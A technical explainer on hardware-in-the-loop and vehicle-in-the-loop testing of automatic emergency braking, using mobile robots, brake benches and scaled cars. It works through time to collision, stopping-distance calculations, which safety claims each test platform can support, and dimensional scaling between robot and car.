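# Hardware-in-the-loop testing of automated driving functions on mobile robots: what it can prove about safety

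## The functions under test and the parts of the test loop

Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing is a method of testing control systems in which real hardware and a simulation exchange signals and react to each other in real time. Carmakers use it for single electronic units. An anti-lock brake controller, for example, sits on a bench and receives imitation sensor signals from a computer model of the car, its brake hydraulics and the road. Developers of automated driving extend the method to mobile robots. They put a collision-avoidance or braking function on a small robot that physically drives and brakes, and they simulate other parts of the test, perhaps the traffic or the sensor input. They hope to learn something about how the function would behave in a car before putting a real car at risk.

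Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. It suits this kind of test because the event lasts only a few seconds and has a clear result. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, also includes under AEB the force a system adds when the driver brakes too weakly. The European Union has required AEB in newly registered cars since July 2024.

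### One braking event, from sensor to brake

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) built a deliberately simple automatic emergency braking (AEB) function. If a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary one, for example, the function first detects the stationary car. It then predicts where both vehicles will be over the next five seconds, using their present position, heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration, and checks whether their predicted outlines touch. If the predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds, the function brakes partially when less than 1.6 seconds remain before impact and fully when less than 0.6 seconds remain. Betschinske and Peters took the two braking thresholds from an early commercial system of 2009.

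Detection was easy there because the function received exact positions and speeds for anything inside its field of view. Real sensors don't provide such exact data. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that starts from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software discards every laser return outside the corridor that the car's body is about to sweep, groups the remaining points into objects, and follows each object from scan to scan to estimate its speed. It then decides whether to request hard braking. A position is available from the first scan but a reliable speed is not, so the function can also brake on position alone when something appears suddenly. One of its rules requires three urgent scans in a row, which takes 0.2 seconds from the first to the third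 at ten scans a second. That wait protects against braking for a single noisy measurement, but the car travels farther before it brakes.

Brake force builds up with a delay after the brake request. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the brake as a first-order lag, in which the actual deceleration approaches the commanded one at a rate proportional to the remaining difference. In the simulation by Pan and colleagues, the brake has no effect for 0.2 seconds, and deceleration then rises towards 7.5 m/s² with a further lag of 0.15 seconds. *Will it stop?* (2026) found that AEB on production cars goes quickly from its first response to braking harder than 5 m/s², and that an audible warning typically sounds about a second before the braking starts.

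### Time to collision and stopping distance

The "time left" in the last step is the time to collision (TTC), which is the time until two objects collide if both keep their present motion. UN Regulation No. 152, the international rule for AEB in cars and vans, defines it as the distance to the target along the direction of travel divided by the relative speed in that direction. (The Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces a recent text of the regulation.) For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary car 20 m ahead has a TTC of 1.4 seconds.

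"Present motion" hides a choice. Take two cars 10 m apart, both at 50 km/h, and let the one in front brake at 6 m/s². At the first instant the relative speed is zero, so the regulation's division gives no collision at all. Pan and colleagues include acceleration, write the gap after a time t as

gap(t) = s − v_rel·t − ½·a_rel·t²

where s is the present gap and v_rel and a_rel are the relative speed and acceleration, and take as TTC the first moment at which the gap reaches zero. For the same two cars this gives 1.8 seconds. Anyone who reads a TTC in a test report needs to know which of the two calculations produced it.

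Whether the car can still stop depends on distance. Let v be its speed, t the whole delay between the moment the danger becomes detectable and the moment the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration, assumed constant. During the delay the car covers v·t. It then needs v/a seconds to come to rest, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

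At 13.9 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car travels 4.2 m before it starts to slow and about 12 m more before it stops, roughly 16.2 m in all. Pan and colleagues use the same expression, plus a safety buffer, to set how far ahead their function checks for an emergency.

A deceleration of 8 m/s² is hard braking on a good surface, since the regulation's dry test road must allow at least 9 m/s², or the car's own maximum if that is lower. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 milliseconds for the software of one automated racing car. The brake model of Pan and colleagues would add about 0.35 seconds by itself, since a first-order lag lengthens the stop by nearly as much as a pure delay of the same length. The assumed delay of 0.3 seconds is therefore reasonable for the software or the brake alone, but optimistic for both together. With 0.6 seconds,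 the same stop takes about 20.4 m. Each extra tenth of a second adds 1.4 m at this speed, about as much as losing 1 m/s² of braking.

A fixed TTC threshold is a crude trigger because the TTC at which a car must start to react to a stationary obstacle depends on its speed. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives this TTC as t + v/(2a), which is 1.17 seconds at 50 km/h but only 0.73 seconds at 25 km/h. If a function at 50 km/h did not react until the TTC fell to 0.6 seconds, with the same delay and no earlier partial braking, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h.

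Many functions calculate a time to brake, the time left until the last moment when full braking can still avoid the crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses that moment to determine why a simulated AEB failed in reconstructed accidents. The function may have detected the other vehicle too late, waited because the driver could still have steered clear, or had a TTC threshold that prevented it from braking early enough.

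Other conditions can make the TTC threshold irrelevant. The prototype in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) divides radar distance by closing speed to get TTC, subtracts one second, and brakes if less than 2.5 seconds remain, provided that a camera check passes and the object is between 3 and 25 m away. At closing speeds above roughly 26 km/h, every object within 25 m already meets the time condition, so the distance limit determines when braking can start. A tester who varied only the TTC threshold at 50 km/h would see no change and might draw the wrong conclusion.

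### What closes the loop

Betschinske and Peters ran their function over drone recordings of real traffic. It issued 358 braking requests, none of which changed the recorded car's motion. An open-loop test like this shows when a function would have braked, but not whether the car would have stopped.

In a closed loop, the brake request changes the vehicle's motion, which changes what the sensors observe next, and the function then decides again. This can expose faults that replaying a recording cannot. For instance, a function might release the brake as soon as the first slowing raises the time to collision (TTC) above its threshold, and then have to brake again with less room.

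A test loop made only of software can run at any pace because the simulator and the driving software can wait for each other. With real hardware in the loop, the simulation must run in real time, which means that every step finishes before the hardware needs its result. If a simulator needs 150 milliseconds to compute 100 milliseconds of traffic, a moving robot travels on in the meantime and receives an outdated picture of the simulated world. The late result adds delay to the test, which increases the v·t term.

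*SWIFT* (2026) tested how well an automated driving system tolerates delay by holding back each command for a set time while the simulated traffic moved on. The driving score fell from 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.24 with 500 and 11.32 with 1,000. These scores cover whole routes, not single emergency stops. The system also decided less often as the delay grew, so the scores reflect both late and infrequent actions, but a slow test rig would cause both.

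### Four labels and six parts

Engineers name these tests after whatever is real in the loop:

- In a software-in-the-loop (SiL) test, the driving software runs against a fully simulated vehicle and surroundings.
- In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real hardware, often the control computer, exchanges signals with the simulation.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) test, a real vehicle or robot moves physically while its sensor inputs or surroundings are simulated.
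- In a mixed-reality test, software adds simulated objects to the live signals of real sensors on a moving vehicle or robot.

Labels such as HiL and ViL do not specify exactly which parts of the test loop are real. In a HiL test of AEB, one team may feed a finished list of objects into the control computer, while another points the real camera at a screen. Only the second team can discover that the camera software overlooks a pedestrian. ViL tests also differ. The platform AD-VILS combines a real car's motion, position measurement and control computer with simulated perception inputs. Another system, Sim-on-Wheels, keeps the car's real sensors and adds virtual road users, so it could also be called mixed reality. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) puts a real person on a bicycle simulator and a real vehicle on a ViL test bench, but the vehicle's camera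 receives generated images that show the cyclist as an avatar.

The test is easier to understand when described part by part. The six parts used here come from *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping study by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), and the examples apply them to a robot.

| Part | What it covers | Real, in a robot test | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
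| Scenario | Road layout, surface, light and weather | Marked lanes on a laboratory floor | A road in a driving simulator |
| Actors | Other road users and their movements | A second robot crossing the lane | A pedestrian who exists only in software |
| Perception | Sensing, and the observations that reach the function | A lidar on the robot | Computed laser returns, or a finished object list |
| Localization | The estimate of the vehicle's own position and motion | Wheel sensors or a tracking camera | The exact position from the simulator |
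| Actuation | Steering, drive, brakes and the resulting motion | The robot's motors and tyres | A mathematical model of a vehicle |
| Control computer | The driving software and the machine that runs it | The embedded computer intended for the car | The same software on a desktop computer |

The decision logic has no row of its own because it normally belongs to the system under test. A part can be real without resembling its counterpart in a car. A robot's tyres, for example, are real, but they carry a few kilograms on a smooth floor. Similarly, film from a real road shows real traffic, but that traffic cannot react when the robot brakes.

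### Two jobs for a robot

A stand-in robot carries the system under test in place of the car. Researchers often use small racing platforms such as F1TENTH, which have real sensors, computers and motors at reduced size. In the table, a stand-in robot always supplies the actuation and usually some of the perception and localization. Its results apply to a car only to the extent that the robot's delays, braking and view of the scene can be related to the car's.

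A target robot is an actor that represents an obstacle or other road user. It can compute slowly and brake poorly without invalidating the test, but the sensors under test must detect it as the car or pedestrian it represents, and it must follow the same path with the same timing in every run. It should also be what UN Regulation No. 152 calls a "soft target", which suffers and causes minimum damage in a collision. A laboratory may use two identical robots, one as the target and one to carry the function under test, and still need different evidence for each.

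### Why robots come first, and how they mislead

An emergency-braking test is worth running only if the function might fail, and in a car, failure means a crash. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 5 kg robot at 3 m/s carries about 23. In *Simulation to Reality*, Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) give these reasons for starting with small vehicles: low cost, minor consequences of failure, and the ease of running several at once. Full-size trials are the most realistic, but they need expensive vehicles and a lot of space, which makes them impractical for early or frequent testing. In a laboratory, researchers can also repeat the same near-collision fifty times in an afternoon, changing only what they want to study.

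The test loop is useful only if its verdict, the pass or fail result of a run, matches the result a real car would produce. A missed failure is one that occurs in reality but not in the laboratory test, and it gives developers what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. A spurious failure occurs only in the laboratory, and engineers may spend weeks trying to repair a fault caused by the rig.

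In the 50 km/h example, a timing error in the rig can hide a collision or record a false one. The car needs 16.2 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 15 m ahead at about 16 km/h. A rig that reproduces the car's speed and braking but leaves out 0.2 seconds of brake delay stops in 13.4 m and records a pass. If the obstacle is 18 m ahead, the car stops in time, but a rig with an extra 0.2 seconds of delay from a slow radio link needs 19 m and records a collision.

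A false positive of the AEB function, where it brakes unnecessarily, is different from either of these errors. If a robot brakes for a harmless reflection and a car would too, the fault is real. The failure is spurious only if the reflection comes from something peculiar to the laboratory, such as a polished floor that a lidar mounted ten centimetres up detects but a car's sensor would not.

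## Stating the claim and choosing a test platform

Testers have to decide what they want to claim before they choose a platform, because the claim determines which differences between the rig and the car matter. For example, a reflection from a polished laboratory floor spoils a test of lidar detection but does not affect a test of brake pressure.

A testable claim specifies the version of the function, the conditions and the result that counts as a pass. "The emergency braking is safe" is too vague. A usable claim would be that release 3 of the braking software requests full braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact when the car approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h on a straight, dry road. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) similarly describes a test case as a concrete scenario with at least one evaluation criterion. The braking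 claim does not cover the sensors or the brakes, so the test result is not evidence about them.

### What counts as real

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) classifies the parts of a test bench as real, emulated or simulated. A part is real if the bench uses it as planned in the target vehicle. It is emulated if a comparable physical object replaces it and behaves equivalently for the purpose of the test, such as a balloon car in place of a car or a sprinkled lane in place of rain. It is simulated if a software model replaces it.

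By this stricter standard, a robot's tyres are not real, and they count as emulated only once someone has shown that their behaviour is equivalent to that of the car's tyres for the purpose of the test. Where a claim below requires a real part, "real" means the part intended for the car.

### Four claims and the parts they need

The first claim is that the braking logic triggers at the right moment. Testing it requires the product's own decision code and settings, but none of the six parts of the test loop has to be real. A software-in-the-loop (SiL) test is enough if the simulated perception and localization contain realistic errors. For example, if the list of detected objects reaches the logic 0.1 seconds late, the braking request is also 0.1 seconds late, and a simulation with perfect inputs would not reveal this delay. A robot can help because its sensors and radio links produce errors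 that nobody thought to model, but a SiL test covers far more cases for the same effort.

If the claim is that the production computer meets its deadlines, the control computer must be the production unit, running the production software and every other program that will share it in the car. The other five parts can be simulated, as long as the simulation runs in real time, so a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench is enough. The simulator must deliver data in the form and quantity that the car's sensors would. If it sends a finished object list, the perception software has nothing to process and the computer meets its deadlines easily. The simulated street should also be crowded, because more objects usually mean more computation. A robot is useful here only if it carries the production computer, and even then its wheels and motors add little to the test.

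"The brakes deliver the demanded deceleration" combines two claims. The first is that the brake unit builds up the demanded pressure, which a tester can show with real brake hardware on a bench. The second is that the car slows down at the demanded rate. Showing this requires a full-size car on a test track, because the road surface and the whole actuation part, including the car's mass and tyres, must be real. Neither test needs other road users, since a braking request typed into a laptop tests the brakes as well as one from an automatic emergency braking (AEB) function.

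A test of the claim that the sensors detect a pedestrian must use the production detection software and the production sensor, mounted at its intended height and angle behind the intended windscreen or bumper. The pedestrian can be a dummy that produces sensor readings like a person's, perhaps mounted on a drive-over target robot, a flat platform that a car can run over without damage. The lighting and background must match the conditions in the claim. The test doesn't need braking hardware, and part of it can be done with a parked car, although this leaves out the vibration and motion blur that driving adds.

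The claim "The car stops before it hits the pedestrian" combines all of these. Separate tests can support it only if their assumptions are consistent. If the detection test finds that the sensor needs 0.4 seconds to report a pedestrian, but the test of the braking logic assumed 0.1 seconds, both tests can pass and the car can still hit the pedestrian.

### Valid first, then cheap

When several platforms could support the same claim, Steimle and colleagues propose choosing among them in a fixed order. The tester first discards every bench to which the test object cannot connect. For each part of the remaining benches, the tester compares the range in which the part is sufficiently valid with the range the scenario will demand. The tester then checks that connecting the parts introduces no new errors, such as delays between two simulation models, and only then chooses the cheapest remaining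 bench. An earlier scheme by Schuldt treated model quality as one item in a cost score, alongside time and money. Steimle and colleagues object that a very low price could then offset a bench's invalidity, so they require validity before comparing costs.

The worked example tests a motorway driving function running on its intended control unit. Another car cuts in 20 m ahead, and the test passes if the two cars never touch. The control unit cannot connect to a pure software-in-the-loop bench, which leaves a hardware-in-the-loop bench with a simple vehicle model, the same bench with a more detailed model, and a test vehicle. Their cost scores are 3, 4 and 8, respectively. The engineers expect gentle braking and choose the simple model, which is valid up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. During the test, however, the function swerves into the next lane at 3.5 m/s². Because this exceeds the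 model's limit, the result is void whether or not the cars touched, and the engineers have to repeat the test with the detailed model.

The ranges in the example are invented, but they show how an AEB test could go wrong. The simple model is valid up to 6 m/s² of braking and the detailed one up to 8 m/s², so a full emergency stop at 8 m/s² would rule out the simple model and put the detailed one at the limit of its range. The check after the run is as important as the choice of model, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the function will do.

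The method's weak point is its input, because experts have to estimate many of the validity ranges it relies on. Steimle and colleagues found accepted measures of validity for some vehicle models but none for most sensor models and emulated parts, and they concede that an automated version of the method, strictly applied, would have to reject every part without an objectively determined range. A new laboratory robot has no such range, so its results describe only the robot until someone compares it with a car.

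### VEHIL: a full-size car among robots

VEHIL, short for vehicle hardware-in-the-loop, is a laboratory concept from the Dutch research organisation TNO. A complete full-size car carrying the system under test stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let its wheels turn while its body stays in place. Mobile robots, called target robots, drive around in front of the car to represent other traffic.

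The design relies on the fact that a distance sensor responds to relative motion. If the car's wheels turn at a speed v_c and the simulated vehicle ahead travels at v_t, the robot has to approach the car at

v_robot = v_c − v_t

Suppose a car at 100 km/h is closing on a lorry at 80 km/h. The robot rolls towards the stationary car at 20 km/h. In four seconds, the car would cover 111 m on a real motorway, but the robot needs only 22 m of hall. When the AEB function brakes, the rollers measure the drop in wheel speed, and the control computer slows the robot by the same amount. Once both simulated vehicles travel at 80 km/h, the robot stands still. If the car keeps braking, the robot backs away.

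The saving disappears with a stationary obstacle. If the simulated car is travelling at 50 km/h, the robot must approach at 50 km/h, and if the function fails to brake, something has to stop or divert the robot before contact. Turns are also difficult to reproduce. If the simulated car turns at a rate ω, an object at distance r has to move sideways at ω·r to appear in the right place. At 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, a robot 30 m away would need a sideways speed of 6 m/s.

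VEHIL keeps the production sensors, control computer and brakes in the loop together, which is rare in a laboratory. It can therefore support claims about target detection, triggering and computer deadlines. It cannot support claims about false alarms from roadside objects, because a wall in the hall stays still relative to the car instead of approaching at the car's speed, as it would on a road. When the car's wheels turn at 50 km/h, its radar therefore measures the wall as something travelling alongside at 50 km/h.

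When a car brakes on rollers, its body does not slow down, so its weight does not shift onto the front wheels and its acceleration sensor reads close to zero even during an emergency stop. A tester can measure how quickly the brakes act on the wheels, but the stopping distance on a road has to come from a model or a track test.

### The Florence brake bench

A claim that is only about the brakes and the logic that commands them can be tested without most of the car. *Modelling, testing and validation of an innovative AEB control logic* (Veneroso, Alfatti and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on a Meccanica 42 driving simulator with a real brake system attached. A real-time computer simulates the target ahead and the car, including its deceleration. It sends brake requests over the type of data network found in cars to a commercial brake-by-wire unit, which turns electrical commands into real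 hydraulic pressure. The unit pushes fluid through brake lines of real length and diameter into four callipers, which clamp a disc that does not rotate.

Researchers at the University of Florence wanted to know whether an AEB function could compensate for slow brakes. The function continuously calculates three stopping distances, v²/(2a), for decelerations of 2, 4 and 8 m/s². At 40 km/h these are about 31, 15 and 8 m. As the gap to the target shrinks to each of these distances plus a safety margin, the function first warns the driver, then brakes partially, then brakes fully.

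The plain version then requests a constant 4 or 8 m/s². The corrected version recalculates at every step the deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the margin. For a stationary target this follows from the stopping distance:

a = v² / (2(s − m))

where s is the gap and m the margin. If the brakes do nothing for 0.2 seconds at 40 km/h, the car covers 2.2 m and the required deceleration rises from 4 to about 4.7 m/s². The function asks for more braking without needing to know why the car is late.

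The team ran two scenarios from the consumer safety programme Euro NCAP, one with a stationary target and one with a slower-moving one. It repeated both with a second brake system, mounted on an experimental car. This system reached its target pressure much faster but then oscillated. Both versions of the logic avoided a collision in all 20 simulated cases. In a run at 40 km/h, the corrected version stopped 0.98 m from the target and the plain version 0.76 m.

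A difference of 22 cm proves little by itself. The better evidence is that the corrected version left similar gaps with both brake systems, while the plain version's gaps varied widely. Real brake hardware was useful here because a software brake with one assumed delay could easily have missed that variation. Veneroso and colleagues also name air temperature and brake fluid age as reasons why brake response is hard to predict, but their tests compare brake systems and vary neither. Since the disc never turns, the bench cannot test how heat affects the brakes or how well tyres grip a wet road.

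### A 1:10 car in a simulated town

Almost any laboratory can afford a small-scale car. *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (Li, Auerbach and Okhrin, 2024) surveys such platforms, and the most common size among them is 1:10. Donkeycar, a simple design built around a hobby vehicle and a camera, costs about $350. F1TENTH, with a lidar and a stronger computer, costs about $3,800. AutoRally, at 1:5, costs about $10,000 and needs outdoor space. Many older and educational robots, unlike cars, turn by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds. That hardly matters for straight-line braking but rules them out for tests in which the function may also steer.

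Li and colleagues stress that these platforms are meant for teaching and research on small cars, not for producing results that transfer to full-size vehicles. A tester who makes a claim about a full-size car has to show that the results transfer. Testers using miniature platforms such as MMRHP face the same problem.

In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) connected an F1TENTH car to Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. The car drives in a laboratory space of 7 by 3 m, while the simulated town measures 70 by 30 m and contains a figure-of-eight road with five pedestrian crossings and two junctions. Cameras on the laboratory walls track markers on the car and report its position and speed. Prescan moves a virtual copy of the car to match, computes what the copy's sensors would register, and sends those readings to the controller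 on the real car. The controller sets the steering and speed, the car moves, and the cycle repeats. A projector shows the town on the floor only for people watching.

One version of the safety function under test slows the car when a pedestrian or red light is 10 to 15 m away and commands a speed of zero at 10 m or less. The team also generated the function automatically from traffic rules written in formal logic. In the experiments, the real car stopped for virtual pedestrians and kept its distance from a virtual car ahead.

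These runs support the claim that the stopping logic works on a physical vehicle that follows commands imperfectly. They provide less evidence about emergency braking, because the safety function commands a speed but not a deceleration, so the small car's motor controller determines how hard it brakes. The cars stopped in the experiments, but Zhang and colleagues report no stopping distances. The runs also don't test detection, because the simulator supplies the sensor data. Zhang and colleagues list the missing vision system as a limitation, along with the small laboratory.

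Timing needs particular care with this design. The team writes that running all programs independently avoids the influence of network delays, but they also report that irregular message timing made the interval between the car's updates hard to determine. Running the programs independently keeps them from holding each other up, but position data can still arrive late.

### ZeloS: a larger robot with its own sensors

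*ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that depends far less on simulation. The robot, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is 117 cm long and weighs 69 kg. It has a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane, sensors on every wheel, and an onboard computer. Each wheel has its own steering and drive motor, and the four drive motors can make all the tyres slip from a standstill. Physical runs need no simulation, but the team also keeps a digital twin, a software model with the same interfaces as the robot, for SiL tests of new code.

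The planner computes a new path five times a second, covering the next four seconds. It constructs an obstacle-free region from the lidar points, shrinks it by the robot's radius, and plans inside it. A second controller corrects the robot's motion 100 times a second. ZeloS carried the chain of office onto the stage at the inauguration of the institute's new president and stayed within 20 mm of its planned position. In a separate run, it steered around an obstacle.

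The measurements from the stage run are an example of evidence about deadlines. The planner had 200 milliseconds for each cycle, took 37.5 on average and was never late. The motion controller had 10 milliseconds, took 5.4 on average and met its deadline in more than 99.7% of cycles. At 100 cycles a second, a miss rate of 0.3% would mean a late result roughly every three seconds, which the average alone would not reveal. Bohn and colleagues planned for late results by having the robot use the next step of the previous result. These numbers are for that software on that Intel processor, and a production control unit would need its own measurements.

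ZeloS is a good platform for showing that a planning method copes with real lidar data and a real moving vehicle, but it can give misleading results for emergency braking. Its motors respond so quickly that the team leaves their delay out of the planning model, whereas a car's brakes may need several tenths of a second to take hold. Braking on ZeloS is therefore an easier task than braking in a car, unless the tester deliberately adds the missing delay. The planner, however, makes the task harder, because it can take up to 0.2 seconds to start processing an obstacle that appears just after a cycle begins. That delay is acceptable for driving onto a stage, but a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 m in that time.

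### A real car in a virtual street

The vehicle-in-virtual-environment method, from Ohio State University, uses a full-size car and simulates everything around it. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration*, let a car drive in a large empty area such as a car park. A connection box cuts off the feeds from the car's sensors and replaces them with simulated ones. A precise satellite receiver measures where the car is and which way it points. A computer in the car converts this into a position in a virtual street, generates the sensor data for that position, and passes them to the driving software. The car brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in the simulation. (Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop is a related method.)

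A real pedestrian can also take part. The pedestrian walks in a separate, safe place with a phone that transmits position and heading, and the simulation puts the pedestrian and the car on the same virtual street, where they can collide without anyone getting hurt. A safety driver stays in the car and can override it at any time.

Because the tyres, brakes, mass and road surface are all real, this method can support a claim about deceleration that no small robot can. With the sensor feeds disconnected, it cannot show whether the car's camera would have recognised the pedestrian. The control unit in Cao and colleagues' car is a general-purpose development unit, so its timing is no evidence of a production computer's timing. Their claim that the vehicle "is fully tested" in all combinations of traffic, weather and faults is therefore too strong.

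In the newer study by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, a reader could easily credit one platform with results from another. The team trained a neural network to brake for two pedestrians at a crossing. The network stopped a simulated car from 15 m/s (54 km/h), first in pure simulation and then on a HiL bench. With the real car, the team has so far reported only manual driving, to check that the virtual car followed the same path. The network had not yet controlled the real car, so the study contains no evidence about how that car brakes under the network's control.

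The two paths overlapped perfectly, and Chen and colleagues take this as proof of precise synchronisation. The overlap shows that the conversion between car park and virtual street is correct, but not that the timing is, because a virtual car that follows half a second late draws the same line on the map. At 15 m/s, even a delay of 0.1 seconds puts the virtual car 1.5 m behind the real one, so the software overestimates the distance to the pedestrian by 1.5 m. The team leaves the effect of such delays to future work. Anyone who wants to use this method for AEB should first measure the delays by comparing the positions of the real and virtual cars at the same instant.

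### Testing a copy and reporting on the product

Even on a suitable platform, a test can fail to support the claim because it runs a different function from the one in the claim. This happens easily with robots, because the production code may be confidential or may run only on the production computer, so the laboratory writes a short version of its own. The report then concludes that "the AEB system" avoids the collision, although the laboratory tested only its own version.

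Suppose the product delays full braking until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, to avoid unnecessary interventions. The laboratory's copy leaves out this rule and brakes whenever the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the copy requests braking 19.4 m before a stationary car. With the 0.3-second delay and 8 m/s² deceleration from the earlier example, stopping takes 16.2 m, so the copy passes the test.

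Now suppose the obstacle overlaps the car's path by 1 m, and the product is designed for a driver who can swerve at 5 m/s². Moving 1 m sideways takes √(2·1/5), or about 0.63 seconds. The product therefore waits to brake until the TTC is 0.63 seconds, when the obstacle is 8.8 m away, and hits it at about 39 km/h. The laboratory test misses this failure even if the robot, the sensors and the timing are all excellent.

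Steimle and colleagues classify the test object in the same way as any other part of the bench. They count a series-production control unit as real, a development control unit as emulated, and software running in a development environment as simulated. The same distinction applies to the code. Alfatti, Garinei and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Hardware in the Loop Testing of AEB Controllers*, put a production brake-by-wire unit on a driving simulator and compared two braking controllers, one of which "reproduces the unit stock functionality". They rightly label it a reproduction, because a reader who noticed only the words "commercial production brake by wire unit" could mistake the results for those of the production AEB function.

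Ideally, the laboratory runs the product's own code on the robot and changes only the connections to the sensors and motors. If it has to use a copy of the function instead, it can feed the same recorded situations to the copy and the product and compare when each requests braking. The robot's results provide some evidence about the product's logic where the two agree. If they differ, the report should describe the function as a copy and list what it leaves out. Changing the original code's speed and distance thresholds to suit a small robot also makes it a modified function.

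### Platforms and claims compared

The table assumes that the platform runs the product's own code. The simple benches in its first two rows are enough for claims about triggering and deadlines.

| Platform | Real parts | Simulated parts | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiL test | None | All six | The logic triggers at the right moment, given the modelled sensor errors | Computer deadlines, braking, detection |
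| HiL bench with production computer | Control computer | The other five | The computer meets its deadlines under the simulated load | Braking, detection by real sensors |
| VEHIL | The car's sensors, computer and brakes; physical target robots | Traffic scenario and the car's motion along the road | Detection of the target, triggering, computer deadlines | Stopping distance on a road, false alarms from the roadside |
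| Florence brake bench | Brake unit, lines and callipers | Car, tyres, road, target and sensor data | Brake pressure follows the request; the logic copes with the brakes on the bench | Tyre grip, effects of brake heat, detection |
| 1:10 car with simulator | The small car's motors, tyres and computer | Town, road users and sensor data | The logic works on a moving vehicle with imperfect control | A car's deceleration, production deadlines, detection |
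| ZeloS | The robot's own lidar, localization, motors and computer; physical obstacles | None in physical runs | Planning and control work with real lidar data; deadlines on the robot's computer | A car's deceleration, production deadlines, detection by the car's sensors |
| Vehicle in virtual environment | The car's motion, tyres and brakes; the test surface | Street, road users and sensor data | Deceleration on that surface; stopping for simulated road users, once the delay is known | Detection by the car's sensors; production deadlines, unless the production computer is on board |

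## Scaling speed, distance and braking between robot and car

A tester who stops a 1:10 robot in 2.5 m needs a rule for converting that to a car's stopping distance. Multiplying by ten to get 25 m is correct only if the robot's speed, delay and deceleration were also in the right proportion to the car's. Engineers who test model ships and aircraft solve the same problem with dimensional analysis, which compares unitless ratios instead of values in metres and seconds.

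### The Buckingham Pi theorem

This method is based on the Buckingham Pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. The theorem lets engineers rewrite any physically meaningful equation between n quantities, such as speeds, lengths and masses, as an equation between n − k dimensionless ratios, which they call Pi groups. Here k is the number of basic dimensions, usually mass, length and time, that make up the quantities' units.

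*Development of a Scaled Vehicle With Longitudinal Dynamics of an HMMWV* (Verma, Del Vecchio and Fathy, 2008) explains the theorem with a pendulum. The time T of one swing might depend on the pendulum's mass, its length L, gravity g and the starting angle. Including T, there are five quantities in three dimensions, which leaves two ratios. One is the angle, which has no unit, and the other is T·√(g/L). The mass drops out because no other quantity contains kilograms to cancel it. For a given starting angle, T·√(g/L) is the same for every pendulum, so a pendulum one tenth as long swings in √(1/10), or 0.316, of the time.

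*Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) describes a design method that calculates the ratios for the reference system, then chooses the other system's parameters to match them. Two vehicles with equal ratios are dynamically similar, so results from one can be converted to the other. *Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (2023) illustrates this with a simulated car on a slippery surface. A controller optimised for one size of car works for another, provided the two control problems are dimensionally similar.

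The tester has to choose which quantities belong in the equation, because the theorem does not identify them. Leaving out one that matters causes most of the trouble with small robots, since the remaining ratios can all match while the two vehicles behave differently.

### Four ratios for braking

For an emergency stop, the list starts with the stopping distance d, the speed v, the delay t, the deceleration a and gravity g. The wheelbase L, the distance between the front and rear axles, represents the size of the vehicle. These six quantities contain only length and time, so there are four ratios:

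- d/L is the stopping distance measured in wheelbases.
- v²/(gL) relates the speed to the vehicle's size and to gravity.
- a/g is the deceleration as a fraction of gravity. On a level road it cannot exceed the friction coefficient between tyres and surface.
- a·t/v is the delay as a fraction of the time the vehicle needs to brake to a standstill.

Mass is missing because a heavier vehicle needs more braking force but also presses its tyres harder onto the road. Dividing the stopping-distance formula by L and rearranging it gives

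d/L = v²/(gL) · g/a · (a·t/v + ½)

If the three ratios on the right are equal for robot and car, d/L must be equal too.

Gravity is the same in the laboratory as on the road. If friction is also the same, the robot can brake at the car's deceleration, which keeps a/g equal. A 1:10 robot has one tenth of the car's wheelbase, so v² must also be one tenth, which makes the speed 0.316 of the car's. The delay must then also be 0.316 of the car's to keep a·t/v equal. With these values, every distance is one tenth of the car's.

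### The 50 km/h stop at one tenth of the size

The car in the earlier example drives at 13.9 m/s, has a delay of 0.3 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 16.2 m. Its 1:10 counterpart has to drive at 4.39 m/s with a delay of 0.095 seconds. It covers 0.42 m during the delay and 1.21 m while braking, and stops in 1.62 m.

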